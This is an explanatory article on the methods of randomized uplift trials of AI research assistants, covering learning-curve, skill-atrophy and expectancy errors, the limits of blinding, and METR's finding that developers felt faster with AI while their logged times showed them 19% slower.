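# Novelty, learning-curve and expectancy effects in unblindable trials of AI research assistants

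## What a trial of an AI research assistant measures

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that compares people's performance with and without an AI system, or with two different AI systems. Researchers randomly assign who gets the system, or which tasks participants may use it for, and estimate what the AI adds from the difference in speed or quality between the two conditions. Despite the name, some uplift trials have found no gain. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who run such studies. The studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and covered biological risk, cybersecurity, medicine, software engineering and other fields.

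When researchers take part in a trial of a chatbot or coding agent, the result serves as an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. This estimate is hard to interpret because participants know whether they have the tool, so their expectations can change how they work, and because most trials end before people have gotten used to it.

### Why companies and evaluators want the number

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. If that speeds up the work enough, new capabilities could arrive faster than safety research and public institutions can adjust. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argued that companies need data on this to judge whether human review is keeping pace with AI-generated work, and that policymakers need it to decide what companies must report. One of the 14 measures they proposed is a trial that gives the same research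 tasks to people with AI, people alone and AI alone. They rated its feasibility as moderate, partly because expert participants are expensive. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", and the company judged that its model Claude Opus 5 did not cross it.

Other kinds of evidence don't settle the causal question. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave an example from biology. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do the laboratory work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly points out that, in AI development, public benchmarks measure what models can do but not how much faster a company works with them. Records of finished work don't show how long the work would have taken without AI.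 Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate this for engineers' code, but acknowledged that it had no comparison group to check the estimates against.

Even close access to a company does not remove the difficulty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined internal evidence, but Anthropic kept most of the informative part out of the published version. As summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. A randomized comparison is the usual way to make such an attribution more certain.

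### People, tasks and outcomes

A trial can assign the tool to whole people or to single tasks. METR's 2025 trial, reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), randomized by task. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip before each task decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was prohibited, they could still use ordinary search engines. When it was permitted, they could use any AI tool or none, so the trial compared permission with prohibition. Developers used no AI in about 16% of the permitted tasks whose screen recordings the researchers labelled. They reported their own hours, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review, and took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they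 had expected to save time.

The developers described each job before the coin flip, so splitting the same work into more pieces when using AI could not improve the result. Trials that count output lack this protection. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which access to a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. Becker and colleagues objected to such measures because developers with AI may write longer code or break their work into smaller units without getting more done.

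Person-level randomization assigns each participant to one condition for the whole trial. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further). They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the result measures the advantage of one model over the other.

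The AEA RCT Registry lists a much longer person-level trial, still in development, called *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (2026). It will give some doctoral students and junior economists a suite of AI tools that comments on their papers. The control group will again have a lesser AI tool, in this case a general-purpose AI, and will receive the suite after 12 months. The investigators plan to track research quality, paper submissions and job satisfaction over 24 months.

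Assigning tasks rather than people to conditions requires fewer participants, because comparing each person with themselves removes the large differences in speed between people. But participants who choose their own tasks can hold back the ones they would hate to do unaided. METR (2026) met this problem in a second trial with 57 developers, and noted that assigning each person to a single condition would reduce it but worsen another problem, because people who dislike the prospect of working without AI would decline to take part.

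### Time change and speed ratio

Trials report their results on two scales that are easy to confuse. The time change is completion time with AI divided by completion time without it, minus one, so that negative values mean AI saves time. The speed ratio is completion time without AI divided by completion time with it. Writing S for the time change and R for the speed ratio,

R = 1 / (1 + S), and S = 1 / R − 1.

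The developers in METR's 2025 trial forecast that they would take 24% less time with AI, which is a time change of −24% and a speed ratio of 1 / 0.76, or 1.32. Reading this as "24% faster", with a ratio of 1.24, understates the forecast. Their measured time with AI was 19% higher, which is a speed ratio of 1 / 1.19, or 0.84. Speed ratios can also be converted to time changes. Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours is a ratio of 1.26 and a time change of −21%, and the ratio of 1.8 in the fixed-task pilot is a time change of −44%.

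Converting a time change to a speed ratio works for a single result but not for an average. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to halve the time and another expects no change. Their average time change is −25%, which converts to a speed ratio of 1.33, but the average of their two speed ratios is 1.5. Averaging logarithms avoids this problem, because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm. Becker and colleagues estimated their effect from the logarithm of completion time, and the identity below uses the same scale.

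Both numbers also depend on which tasks are counted. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests (packaged changes to code). AI doubles her speed on pull requests but doesn't speed up the documents. Her old workload now takes six hours instead of eight, a speed ratio of 1.33. If she still spends four hours on each, she produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the ratio is 1.5. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of her work lies between these two ratios.

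### What randomization secures

Random assignment makes the two conditions comparable on average. Any difference in how easy the tasks are, or in how able or keen the people are, is due to chance, though such differences can matter in small trials. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks took 34% longer with AI in the raw data. This fell to 19% after the analysts adjusted for the AI tasks happening to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers made before the tasks were randomly assigned.

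Even when the groups in a trial are comparable, the effect it measures can change over time. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes effects in online experiments at Microsoft that grew or shrank as users got to know a feature. For AI assistants, Paskov and colleagues treat an uplift result as the effect of one model on one population at one point in time. One of their interviewees complained that people conflate how well users do with AI now and how well they will do after a few more years of practice.

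Randomization also does not show that the effect comes from the tool alone, since being assigned the tool can change other things too. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomized 31,020 preprints. For about half of them, the authors were emailed AI-generated comments on their paper, and the rest received no email. Treated papers had 12.55% more revisions within a month, or about 0.005 more per paper. An email of any kind might have reminded some authors to revise. The researchers doubted that attention explained the whole effect, because treated authors later used more AI in their writing and their edits tended to be substantive. However, the trial had no group that received an email without comments.

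### The error identity

Let A(t) be the mean logarithm of completion time with the tool, among people with exposure t to it. Let U(t) be the mean log time of the same people on comparable work without the tool, and let U* be the mean log time of otherwise similar people who have never had it. A trial measures A(t) − U(t). The lasting effect, which is what a forecast of research progress needs, is A(∞) − U*: performance once use has settled, against people who never had the tool. Subtracting the second expression from the first, and adding the changes k_A and k_U that knowing the assignment makes to log time with and without the tool, gives

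error = [A(t) − A(∞)] − [U(t) − U*] + [k_A − k_U].

A negative error makes the tool look better than it will prove, and a positive error makes it look worse.

The learning curve affects A(t) − A(∞). People who are still learning what to delegate and how to check the output are slower with the tool than they will be later, so this difference is positive and the trial understates the saving. Novelty can raise or lower the same difference. Temporary enthusiasm for a new tool can make people work faster and inflate the measured saving, while time spent playing with the tool reduces it.

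Skill atrophy affects the term U(t) − U*. If reliance on AI has made people slower without it, U(t) is larger than U*. Because the identity subtracts this difference, the trial overstates the saving. If using AI has taught people things they can still apply without it, the trial understates the saving.

The difference k_A − k_U includes expectancy effects. Enthusiasm among participants with the tool and disappointment among those without it both exaggerate the saving, while those without it who try to prove they can manage unaided reduce it. When participants report their own hours, their expectations can also change the recorded time without changing the work. Paskov and colleagues noted that researchers can treat expectation-driven behaviour as a distortion or as part of realistic AI use. If the aim is to estimate the lasting effect, only the part of the expectancy effect that would disappear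 outside the trial counts as error.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. A job takes 100 minutes for someone who has never used AI and 70 minutes with the tool once its use has settled, so the lasting time change is −30%. During the trial, participants are still learning and need 80 minutes with the tool. They have also lost some of their skill at working without it, and need 110 minutes when they do. The trial gives 80 / 110, a time change of −27%, because the learning error of +0.13 on the log scale and the atrophy error of −0.10 nearly cancel. If enthusiasm also cuts the 80 minutes to 76, the result is −31%. This is close to the lasting change only because the errors happen to offset each other, and the same trial six months earlier or later could be far off.

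In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) developed a formal counterpart for people who make repeated decisions with an algorithm's advice. Their "global effect" corresponds to A(t) − U* and their "skilling effect" to U(t) − U*. They proved that if outcomes steadily improve or worsen with the number of earlier assisted decisions, a trial that randomizes each decision gives a biased estimate of the global effect, because earlier assistance may already have changed the people making the unassisted decisions. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

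Person-level randomization removes the atrophy term only if the control group has never used AI, and such people are now rare. In METR's 2025 trial, 93% of the developers had used tools like ChatGPT before the trial began. The identity is also an idealization because A(∞) applies to a tool that stays the same, but providers update their models, sometimes during a study.

### From software developers to researchers

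Most of the experiments that bear on these terms used software developers, whose work only partly overlaps with AI research. Chan and colleagues divide that research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, with coding mostly in the middle stages. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, though he was substantially uncertain about the share. Under a standard economic model, an eightfold rise in useful code with no gain elsewhere would then multiply a researcher's output by the square root of eight, about 2.8. AI research as a whole would speed up less, to perhaps 1.8 times its previous pace, because progress also depends on computing power. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, but the calculation shows why a speedup in coding does not imply an equal speedup in research.

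Research also differs in kind from the work in METR's 2025 trial, which left out the non-programming tasks in developers' normal work and used tasks averaging two hours. Wang, Liang and colleagues describe research as tacit, highly specialized and dependent on whether expert peers trust the result, and completion time measures none of these qualities. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* reports a 2026 experiment in which 69 students, researchers and developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median completeness of their tasks more than doubled, but median correctness on technical questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%. That loss of understanding matters to a scientist who must defend the result, but completion time does not measure it.

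The signs in the identity follow from its definitions, so they are the same for researchers and programmers, but the sizes may differ. A programmer often learns within the hour whether the AI's code runs, but a researcher may wait weeks to find out whether an AI-suggested experiment was worth doing. Researchers could well take longer, then, both to learn the tool and to correct a mistaken belief in it.

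## Why researchers cannot be blinded, and what can be

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, so that this knowledge cannot affect the result. If everyone in an uplift trial could be blinded, the term k_A − k_U would drop out of the error identity, because nobody can react to an assignment they don't know. In practice, researchers almost always know whether they have an AI assistant, but the people who judge their work and analyse the data don't have to know.

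### Three roles and three biases

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two biases that blinding is meant to prevent. Performance bias is a systematic difference between the groups in how participants behave or in the care they receive. Detection bias is a systematic difference in how outcomes are assessed.

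Blinding participants prevents the performance bias that comes from their enthusiasm or disappointment, and blinding outcome assessors prevents detection bias. For example, a grader who expects AI to improve research reports may score a report more generously if they know the writer had access to AI.

Analysts can also introduce bias. Once the data are in, they may still have to decide whom to exclude, which statistical test to use and what counts as success. If they know which group is which, they may drift towards the choices that give the result they expect. Labelling the groups A and B until these decisions are final prevents this and takes little effort, though there is little evidence on how much it matters. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies that compared blinded with unblinded trials. Only one had data on blinding statisticians,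 and it found no effect, with great uncertainty.

One person can hold two of these roles. A participant who reports her own working hours also assesses the outcome, so blinding other people does not protect that measure.

Blinded assessors can also work out the assignment. Someone grading research reports may recognize AI-written prose and infer which group the report probably came from. Outcomes that a machine can score, such as how fast a program runs, avoid this problem.

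### Why a placebo assistant does not work

A placebo pill works because patients cannot see the active ingredient and only have to swallow the pill. The active ingredient of an AI assistant is its visible output, the text or code that the researcher reads, judges and uses. Paskov and colleagues similarly explain that blinding participants is often infeasible because people interact with the AI openly, in conversation, and as a central part of the task.

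Hiding the assignment from researchers would require giving the control group an assistant whose answers look plausible but are useless. A competent researcher would soon run the code or look up a reference, find it faulty, and after a few such failures suspect the assistant.

An undetected placebo would still slow the control group, because reading and testing useless advice takes time. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with a real assistant, a saving of 20%. If people in the control group waste 15 minutes on the placebo's suggestions, they need 115 minutes, and the measured saving rises to about 30%. Making the placebo's answers mildly useful would reduce the waste, but the trial would then compare a real assistant with a weaker one. Sham AI is easier to use when the supposed help works in the background and leaves participants nothing to check.

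### Masking which model a person has

It is easier to hide which of two models participants have than to hide whether they have AI at all. Both groups see the same interface, with the model's name removed, and both get real help, so neither has to be fooled about whether it has AI. This could be done in a trial like METR's fixed-task pilot, which gave every participant one of two Anthropic models. However, such a trial does not directly compare AI with no AI.

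Participants may still work out which model they have. Trialists call this functional unblinding when the treatment's own effects reveal the assignment. In medicine, Pitre and colleagues write, this can happen through obvious side effects, poorly matched placebos and large benefits. With AI models, the counterpart of a side effect is style. Models differ in answer length, formatting, speed and what they refuse to do, and a daily user may recognize a familiar one within minutes. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed during the planning of a study that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests, and concluded that the provider had updated it. Participants could notice such differences too. Giving every model the same system prompt, with a fixed answer length and format, would hide some of them.

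Quality is harder to hide, because it is what the trial is meant to measure. If the newer model solves problems that the older one cannot, participants will notice, and the larger the true difference, the more of them will guess correctly. This also makes it hard to check whether the masking worked. CONSORT, a reporting standard for medical trials, recommended in 2001 that trialists measure the success of blinding. Later versions dropped the advice because such measurements can mislead people about why blinding failed, a reason that Howick, of the University of Oxford, agreed with. A participant who correctly names the better model at the end of a trial may have identified it on the first day, or may only have noticed that the work went well. Asking for a guess early, before anyone has results to go by, would help to show whether participants recognize the model by its style or by its success.

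### What uplift researchers make of expectancy

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. They found the first candidates through a literature search, AI companies' published reports and a list of published uplift studies that two senior team members compiled. They also asked each interviewee to suggest others. Two people independently coded each transcript for recurring problems and solutions. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and 14 worked for institutions in the United States. A sample like this is suited to identifying problems, but not to measuring how common they are.

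Because participants know they are using AI, a measured gain may reflect their beliefs about what AI can do as well as its actual effect. This is a problem for anyone who treats the gain as a measure of the model's capability. It also makes studies hard to compare if they presented the AI differently or recruited people with different expectations of it.

The paper also rates each problem by how specific it is to language models. Expectancy effects get the middle of three ratings, meaning that earlier kinds of trial had the same problem but the standard remedies are inadequate for trials of language models. This rating is based on the authors' judgement rather than an experiment, and the paper describes it as a rough guide to interpretation. It fits what the interviewees said about the remedies. They discussed blinding assessors and analysts, which does not change how participants behave.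 The only listed solution that the paper's text links to expectancy is analysis after the fact, such as adjusting for participants who broke the rules or studying logs of how they used the AI. Logs cannot show what participants would have done had they not known their assignment.

Paskov and colleagues left open whether expectation-driven behaviour is a confound or part of real AI use. There is a good case for the second view, since people who use AI outside a trial also know they have it, and confidence in the tool may lead them to attempt harder problems there too. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, a survey nested in two trials of a fertility procedure, usefully limits performance bias to behaviour that differs from how people would behave when using the treatment in the real world.

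By that definition, a control group's disappointment is bias, because nobody outside the trial has been randomly denied the tool. Enthusiasm among people who have the AI is harder to classify, because part of it may last. Whether it counts as bias also depends on the trial's purpose. A company that wants to isolate what its model can do would want to remove all of this enthusiasm, including the part that lasts.

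### A laboratory trial with open participants and blinded assessors

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blinded nearly everyone except the participants. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group, so the control participants knew what kind of help they lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The participants worked alone on five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

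The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with only nine successes, this estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but its interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, also included no effect.

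To blind the assessors, the team gave each participant a secret code for submitting samples. Two coordinators, who knew who was in each group but took no part in assessment or analysis, collected the samples. The team mixed samples from both groups and assessed them in batches, so that staff could not infer the group from the timing. This was probably more secure than blinding a grader of written work, because a tube of cells does not show who advised the person who grew it. Instruments also did much of the measuring, which left less room for judgement.

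Blinding the analysts mattered because the team had to change its plans. Successes were too rare for the planned statistical test, so the team replaced it. After the study ended, the team also lowered the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach the original threshold. An analyst who knew the group assignments might have picked a threshold that favoured one group. The team made both changes before unblinding, which largely rules this out.

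None of this could stop participants from reacting to their assignment, by trying harder, giving up or breaking the rules. The trial does offer some indirect evidence on these points:

- **Dropout.** Twelve people in the control group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions, so there is no sign that disappointment drove people away. The team paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing.
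- **Effort.** Both groups reported similar effort and frustration in questionnaires throughout the study.
- **Forbidden AI use.** Four control participants admitted using AI during the study, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change the conclusions.

The assessors also could not judge some outcomes. In a finer analysis of 22 steps towards completing the tasks, the AI group was ahead on 21. But four of these steps, one per task analysed, were recorded from participants' own reports that they had started the task.

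Between the second and the eighth week, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. A shorter trial would therefore have tested people with different expectations. Expectations may still have affected the primary outcome, even though it showed no clear difference, because enthusiasm in one group and determination in the other could have offset each other.

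### How large the bias is in medicine

One way medical researchers have measured the bias from missing blinding is to compare blinded and unblinded conditions within the same trial. *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 12 trials that had randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part of the same study. In the trials of complementary or alternative medicine where patients reported their own outcomes, lack of blinding exaggerated the treatment effect by 0.56 standard deviations.

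Knowing their assignment also changed what patients did. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that control patients were 1.79 times as likely to drop out when they were not blinded. They were also 1.55 times as likely to use other treatments, though the confidence interval for that figure just included no difference. In an uplift trial, the equivalent of using another treatment is a control participant secretly using a chatbot.

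Moustgaard and colleagues cite reviews of 51 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the outcomes. When the outcomes were subjective, unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average.

The other way is a meta-epidemiological study, which compares separate blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment, across many treatments. Moustgaard and colleagues did this for 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. They expressed the bias as a ratio of odds ratios, dividing the odds ratio in unblinded trials by the odds ratio in blinded ones. They coded it so that a value below 1 means the treatment looks better in unblinded trials. If blinded trials give an odds ratio of 0.80 and unblinded ones 0.72, the ratio is 0.90.

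They found no clear average bias. For unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes, the ratio was 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.34. For unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, it was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), and it did not fall as the outcomes became more subjective. The result surprised them, and they recommended that trialists keep blinding where possible until someone replicates the study.

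Later reviews again pointed to a bias. Pitre and colleagues pooled earlier studies and estimated ratios of 0.85 for unblinded patients and 0.82 for unblinded assessors, a modest exaggeration, but rated the certainty of both figures as low. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 such studies and reported ratios of 0.69 for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes and 0.36 for unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes. The second ratio is a very large bias, but it is probably not independent evidence. It seems to rest on the same small set of trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed, because the bias they found, 0.56 standard deviations, converts to a ratio of 0.36 by the usual method, in which the log odds ratio is the standardized difference times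 π/√3.

### How both findings can hold

Imprecision explains part of the disagreement. Moustgaard and colleagues' interval for patient-reported outcomes allows for a substantial exaggeration, and when they excluded trials whose blinding was unclear, the estimate moved from 0.91 to 1.10. But the interval does not include 0.36, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The two methods also covered different treatments. The largest bias was in complementary medicine, where patients may hold strong beliefs about the treatment. Only one of the 18 meta-analyses behind the figure of 0.91 concerned complementary medicine, so the small average bias across medicine is compatible with a large bias in a few settings.

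Comparing separate trials can also hide a bias. Trials that blind patients differ in other ways from trials that don't. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, which would mask any exaggeration from the lack of blinding. Some patients in "blinded" trials work out what they are taking, which makes the two kinds of trial more alike. Meta-analyses in which every trial was blinded, perhaps because the researchers considered blinding essential, could not be included in the comparison. Comparisons within a trial avoid most of these problems, but few trials have the necessary design, and those few may not be typical. Pitre and colleagues add that the bias may run in opposite directions in different trials, and an average near zero would then conceal it.

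For uplift trials, knowing which conditions produce bias is more useful than knowing the average bias. Pitre and colleagues consider performance bias unlikely in an unblinded trial if participants have no other effective treatment available, or if the trial strictly controls such treatments. They consider detection bias unlikely if the outcome needs no interpretation. Trials of AI research assistants often fail the performance-bias test because participants tend to have strong expectations and can change their effort, breaks and methods in ways that nobody controls.

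### Self-reported and recorded time

The second test depends on how a trial measures time. Self-reported hours resemble patient-reported outcomes in unblinded trials, where the within-trial comparisons found the largest bias. A participant's opinion of the tool can influence when she remembers starting, whether she counts an interruption and when she considers the task finished. Recording time with software, using start and stop rules that the researchers fix in advance, removes most of this detection bias.

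Recording completion time does not remove performance bias. Medical researchers worry less about this bias for outcomes such as death, partly because a patient's enthusiasm has little influence on them. But a researcher who wants an AI tool to succeed can work faster, producing a real time saving that the AI did not cause. The closest medical evidence is Moustgaard and colleagues' comparison of blinded and unblinded patients whose outcomes a blinded observer reported, which isolates performance bias. The ratio was 0.98, but the interval ran from 0.69 to 1.39, and the outcomes included deaths and other events that effort can hardly change. Recorded time is still the better measure, but it is objective only to the extent that participants' effort stays constant.

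## Perceived speedup and measured speedup

Participants in an uplift trial can log how long each task took, or they can estimate how much time AI saved them. Estimating the saving is harder, because they have to imagine how long the task would have taken without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, the 16 developers did both. Their logs showed that AI slowed them down, but they believed it had sped them up.

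The trial is now out of date as a measurement of AI, because much stronger models have replaced the ones its developers used. It is still some of the best evidence on how well people judge their own speedup. In 2026, METR knew of no other study that had used the same measure in both a survey and a field experiment on the same people.

### How METR ran the trial

Becker and colleagues recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The average project was ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour because developers paid per task might have split up their work or lowered their standards.

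Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split large ones into pieces of about two hours where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then ran the simulated coin flip, which allowed AI for 136 of the completed tasks and prohibited it for 110. When developers used AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Fewer than half had used Cursor before, so the researchers trained everyone in its basic functions.

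The developers logged their active working time on each task. At the end of the study, they answered a single question about how much AI had changed their speed, writing 2 for twice as fast, 1 for no difference and 0.5 for half as fast.

### From logged times to a 19% slowdown

The forecasts show what the developers expected, but they also measure how hard each task was. Becker and colleagues used the forecast of the time without AI in this regression:

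log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε.

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the forecast time without AI. The coefficient δ measures how strongly actual times rise with forecast times, α is the intercept, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β is the average difference in log time between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks with the same forecast time where it was prohibited.

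Using logarithms makes the effect proportional, so AI changes the time for short and long tasks by the same percentage. Including the forecast makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in completion times comes from differences in task size. Random assignment protects β from bias even if the forecasts are poor.

To turn β into a time change, undo the logarithm. A task's time is e^α · F^δ · e^(β·AI) · e^ε. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it, for tasks with the same forecast, cancels everything except e^β. The time change is therefore

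S = exp(β) − 1.

The cancellation requires the average of e^ε to be the same in both conditions. If AI made completion times more variable, for instance by saving hours on some tasks and wasting hours on others, these averages would differ and exp(β) would no longer equal the ratio of average times. Becker and colleagues checked for unequal spread and found none.

The estimated slowdown of 19% (β ≈ 0.17) has a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%, which barely excludes zero. The interval treats the 246 tasks as independent, although only 16 developers did them, so it probably understates how much the result could change with 16 different developers.

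The estimate holds up under other analyses of the same data. Leaving out 25 early tasks that the researchers had randomized by another method gave a slowdown of 20%. About 12% of the tasks had not been through review when the study ended, so the researchers filled in an average time for the corrections that would have followed. Replacing those averages with extreme values that favoured one condition or the other gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

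### What developers and experts expected

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They gave the experts a detailed description of the trial and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. The speed ratios below are converted from the average time changes.

| Estimate | Time change | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
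| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.98 to 0.72) |

No machine-learning expert predicted a slowdown. The economists disagreed more among themselves, and the most pessimistic of them expected tasks to take 82% longer.

The developers' estimate after the study missed the measured result by 39 percentage points. Sampling error does not explain this gap, because they would have been wrong about the direction even if the true slowdown were only 2%. The method of calculation does not explain it either. The developers' forecast that tasks would take 24% less time with AI comes from dividing average times, about 85 minutes with AI by 112 without. Dividing the measured average times in the same way gives the raw 34% slowdown,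 which would make the gap larger.

The developers could forecast fairly well how long their tasks would take. Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 when AI was permitted and 0.59 when it was prohibited. The developers also had some sense of where AI would help. On tasks where they predicted a saving of at least a third, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. A company that surveyed developers like these could learn which kinds of work AI suits best, but it would get the overall effect wrong.

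### Whether the logs can be trusted

The 19% slowdown is based on times that the developers reported, so the gap between perceived and measured speed could come from errors in those times rather than in the developers' opinions. Becker and colleagues checked the reported times against the developers' screen recordings. On the tasks that had recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by reported time.

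This agreement makes it unlikely that biased logging produced the slowdown. So does the direction of the result, because people who believe in AI might unconsciously under-report the time they spent on tasks with it, which would have hidden a slowdown. But the recordings have gaps, because many developers did not record small changes they made after a review.

The check also showed that the developers recorded the length of individual tasks about as accurately as video did, so their error must have come mainly from comparing tasks done with AI to the same tasks without it.

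### Why the developers misjudged the effect

Developers may overlook time spent waiting for AI to respond and checking what it wrote, because little of it feels like work, but this could explain only part of the gap between their estimate and the measured result. Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 44 recordings of tasks where AI was permitted. The developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for output and 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. Based on the trial's measurements, a job that needs 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it. The developers' estimate implies 80 minutes, a gap of 39. Waiting and reviewing account for 13% of the 119 minutes, or about 15. A developer who forgot all 15 would still remember the job as taking 104 minutes, slightly longer than without AI.

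Overlooked time could therefore explain at most about two-fifths of the gap. The share could be somewhat higher on long tasks, because the researchers labelled shorter recordings first, and the calculation leaves out time spent writing prompts. But the logs matched the recordings, which suggests that developers counted this time when they wrote down their hours.

Another possibility is that developers mistook ease for speed. One said that tasks with AI felt like less effort, and another that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference in effort. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which Becker and colleagues took as a sign that they were getting something valuable from it. This is weak evidence of a misperception, though, because someone can knowingly accept slower work that is more pleasant. The trial also asked developers to rate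 the effort of each task from 1 to 5. If ease explains the gap, the developers who found work with AI easiest should also have overestimated its speed the most. Comparing these ratings with their final estimates would test this.

A strong prior belief fits the data better. The developers expected a saving of 24% before the trial and estimated 20% after it, so their experience moved them only about a tenth of the way to the measured result. The experts, who had done none of the tasks, were even more optimistic. How AI-assisted work felt during the trial cannot have created a belief that people already held.

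Weeks of experience may have changed developers' estimates so little because each developer did only about 15 tasks, which varied greatly in length. The standard deviation of their forecast times was 63 to 80 minutes, whereas a 19% slowdown adds only about 20 minutes to a typical task. If a developer whose task times had a standard deviation of 70 minutes compared her average time on eight tasks with AI and seven without, the difference would have a standard error of 36 minutes. Even if her tasks varied only half as much, the standard error would be 18 minutes, nearly as large as the effect. She could therefore have learned little from studying her own logs carefully, and she may have answered the final question from memory.

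Developers also did each task only once, so after finishing one with AI, they could only guess how long it would have taken without it. They never found out how wrong a particular guess was. Their forecasts for unaided work had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times, which means they explained only about a third of the variation. A person with no expectations should guess too high as often as too low, but the developers' prior belief pushed their guesses in AI's favor. The belief and the lack of a comparison together explain both the direction of the error and its persistence. Becker and colleagues suspect that the belief may also have led developers to use AI on tasks where it slowed them down.

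### An experiment in which people underestimated the gain

In an earlier experiment, participants instead underestimated the speedup. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, had programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a person types, took 56% less time than those who could not. Participants estimated the gain at about 35%. The measured speed ratio was 2.27, well above their estimate whether they meant 35% less time (1.54) or 35% more work in the same time (1.35).

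Becker and colleagues criticized the task as unrepresentative of most software work and probably similar to much of the model's training data. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to everyday speedup, but it is still a useful test of the explanations above. If people overlook waiting time or confuse ease with speed, they should overestimate the speedup from AI. They would underestimate it only if something stronger pushed the other way.

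Participants in both experiments may have expected AI to help somewhat and adjusted too little when a task was unusually favourable or unfavourable. This would explain why both groups estimated moderate time savings of 20% to 35%, although the measured time changes were −56% and +19%. Two experiments with different tools and tasks cannot establish this as a rule. They do show that people can either underestimate or overestimate the speedup, so researchers cannot recover the true effect by subtracting a standard amount from what people report.

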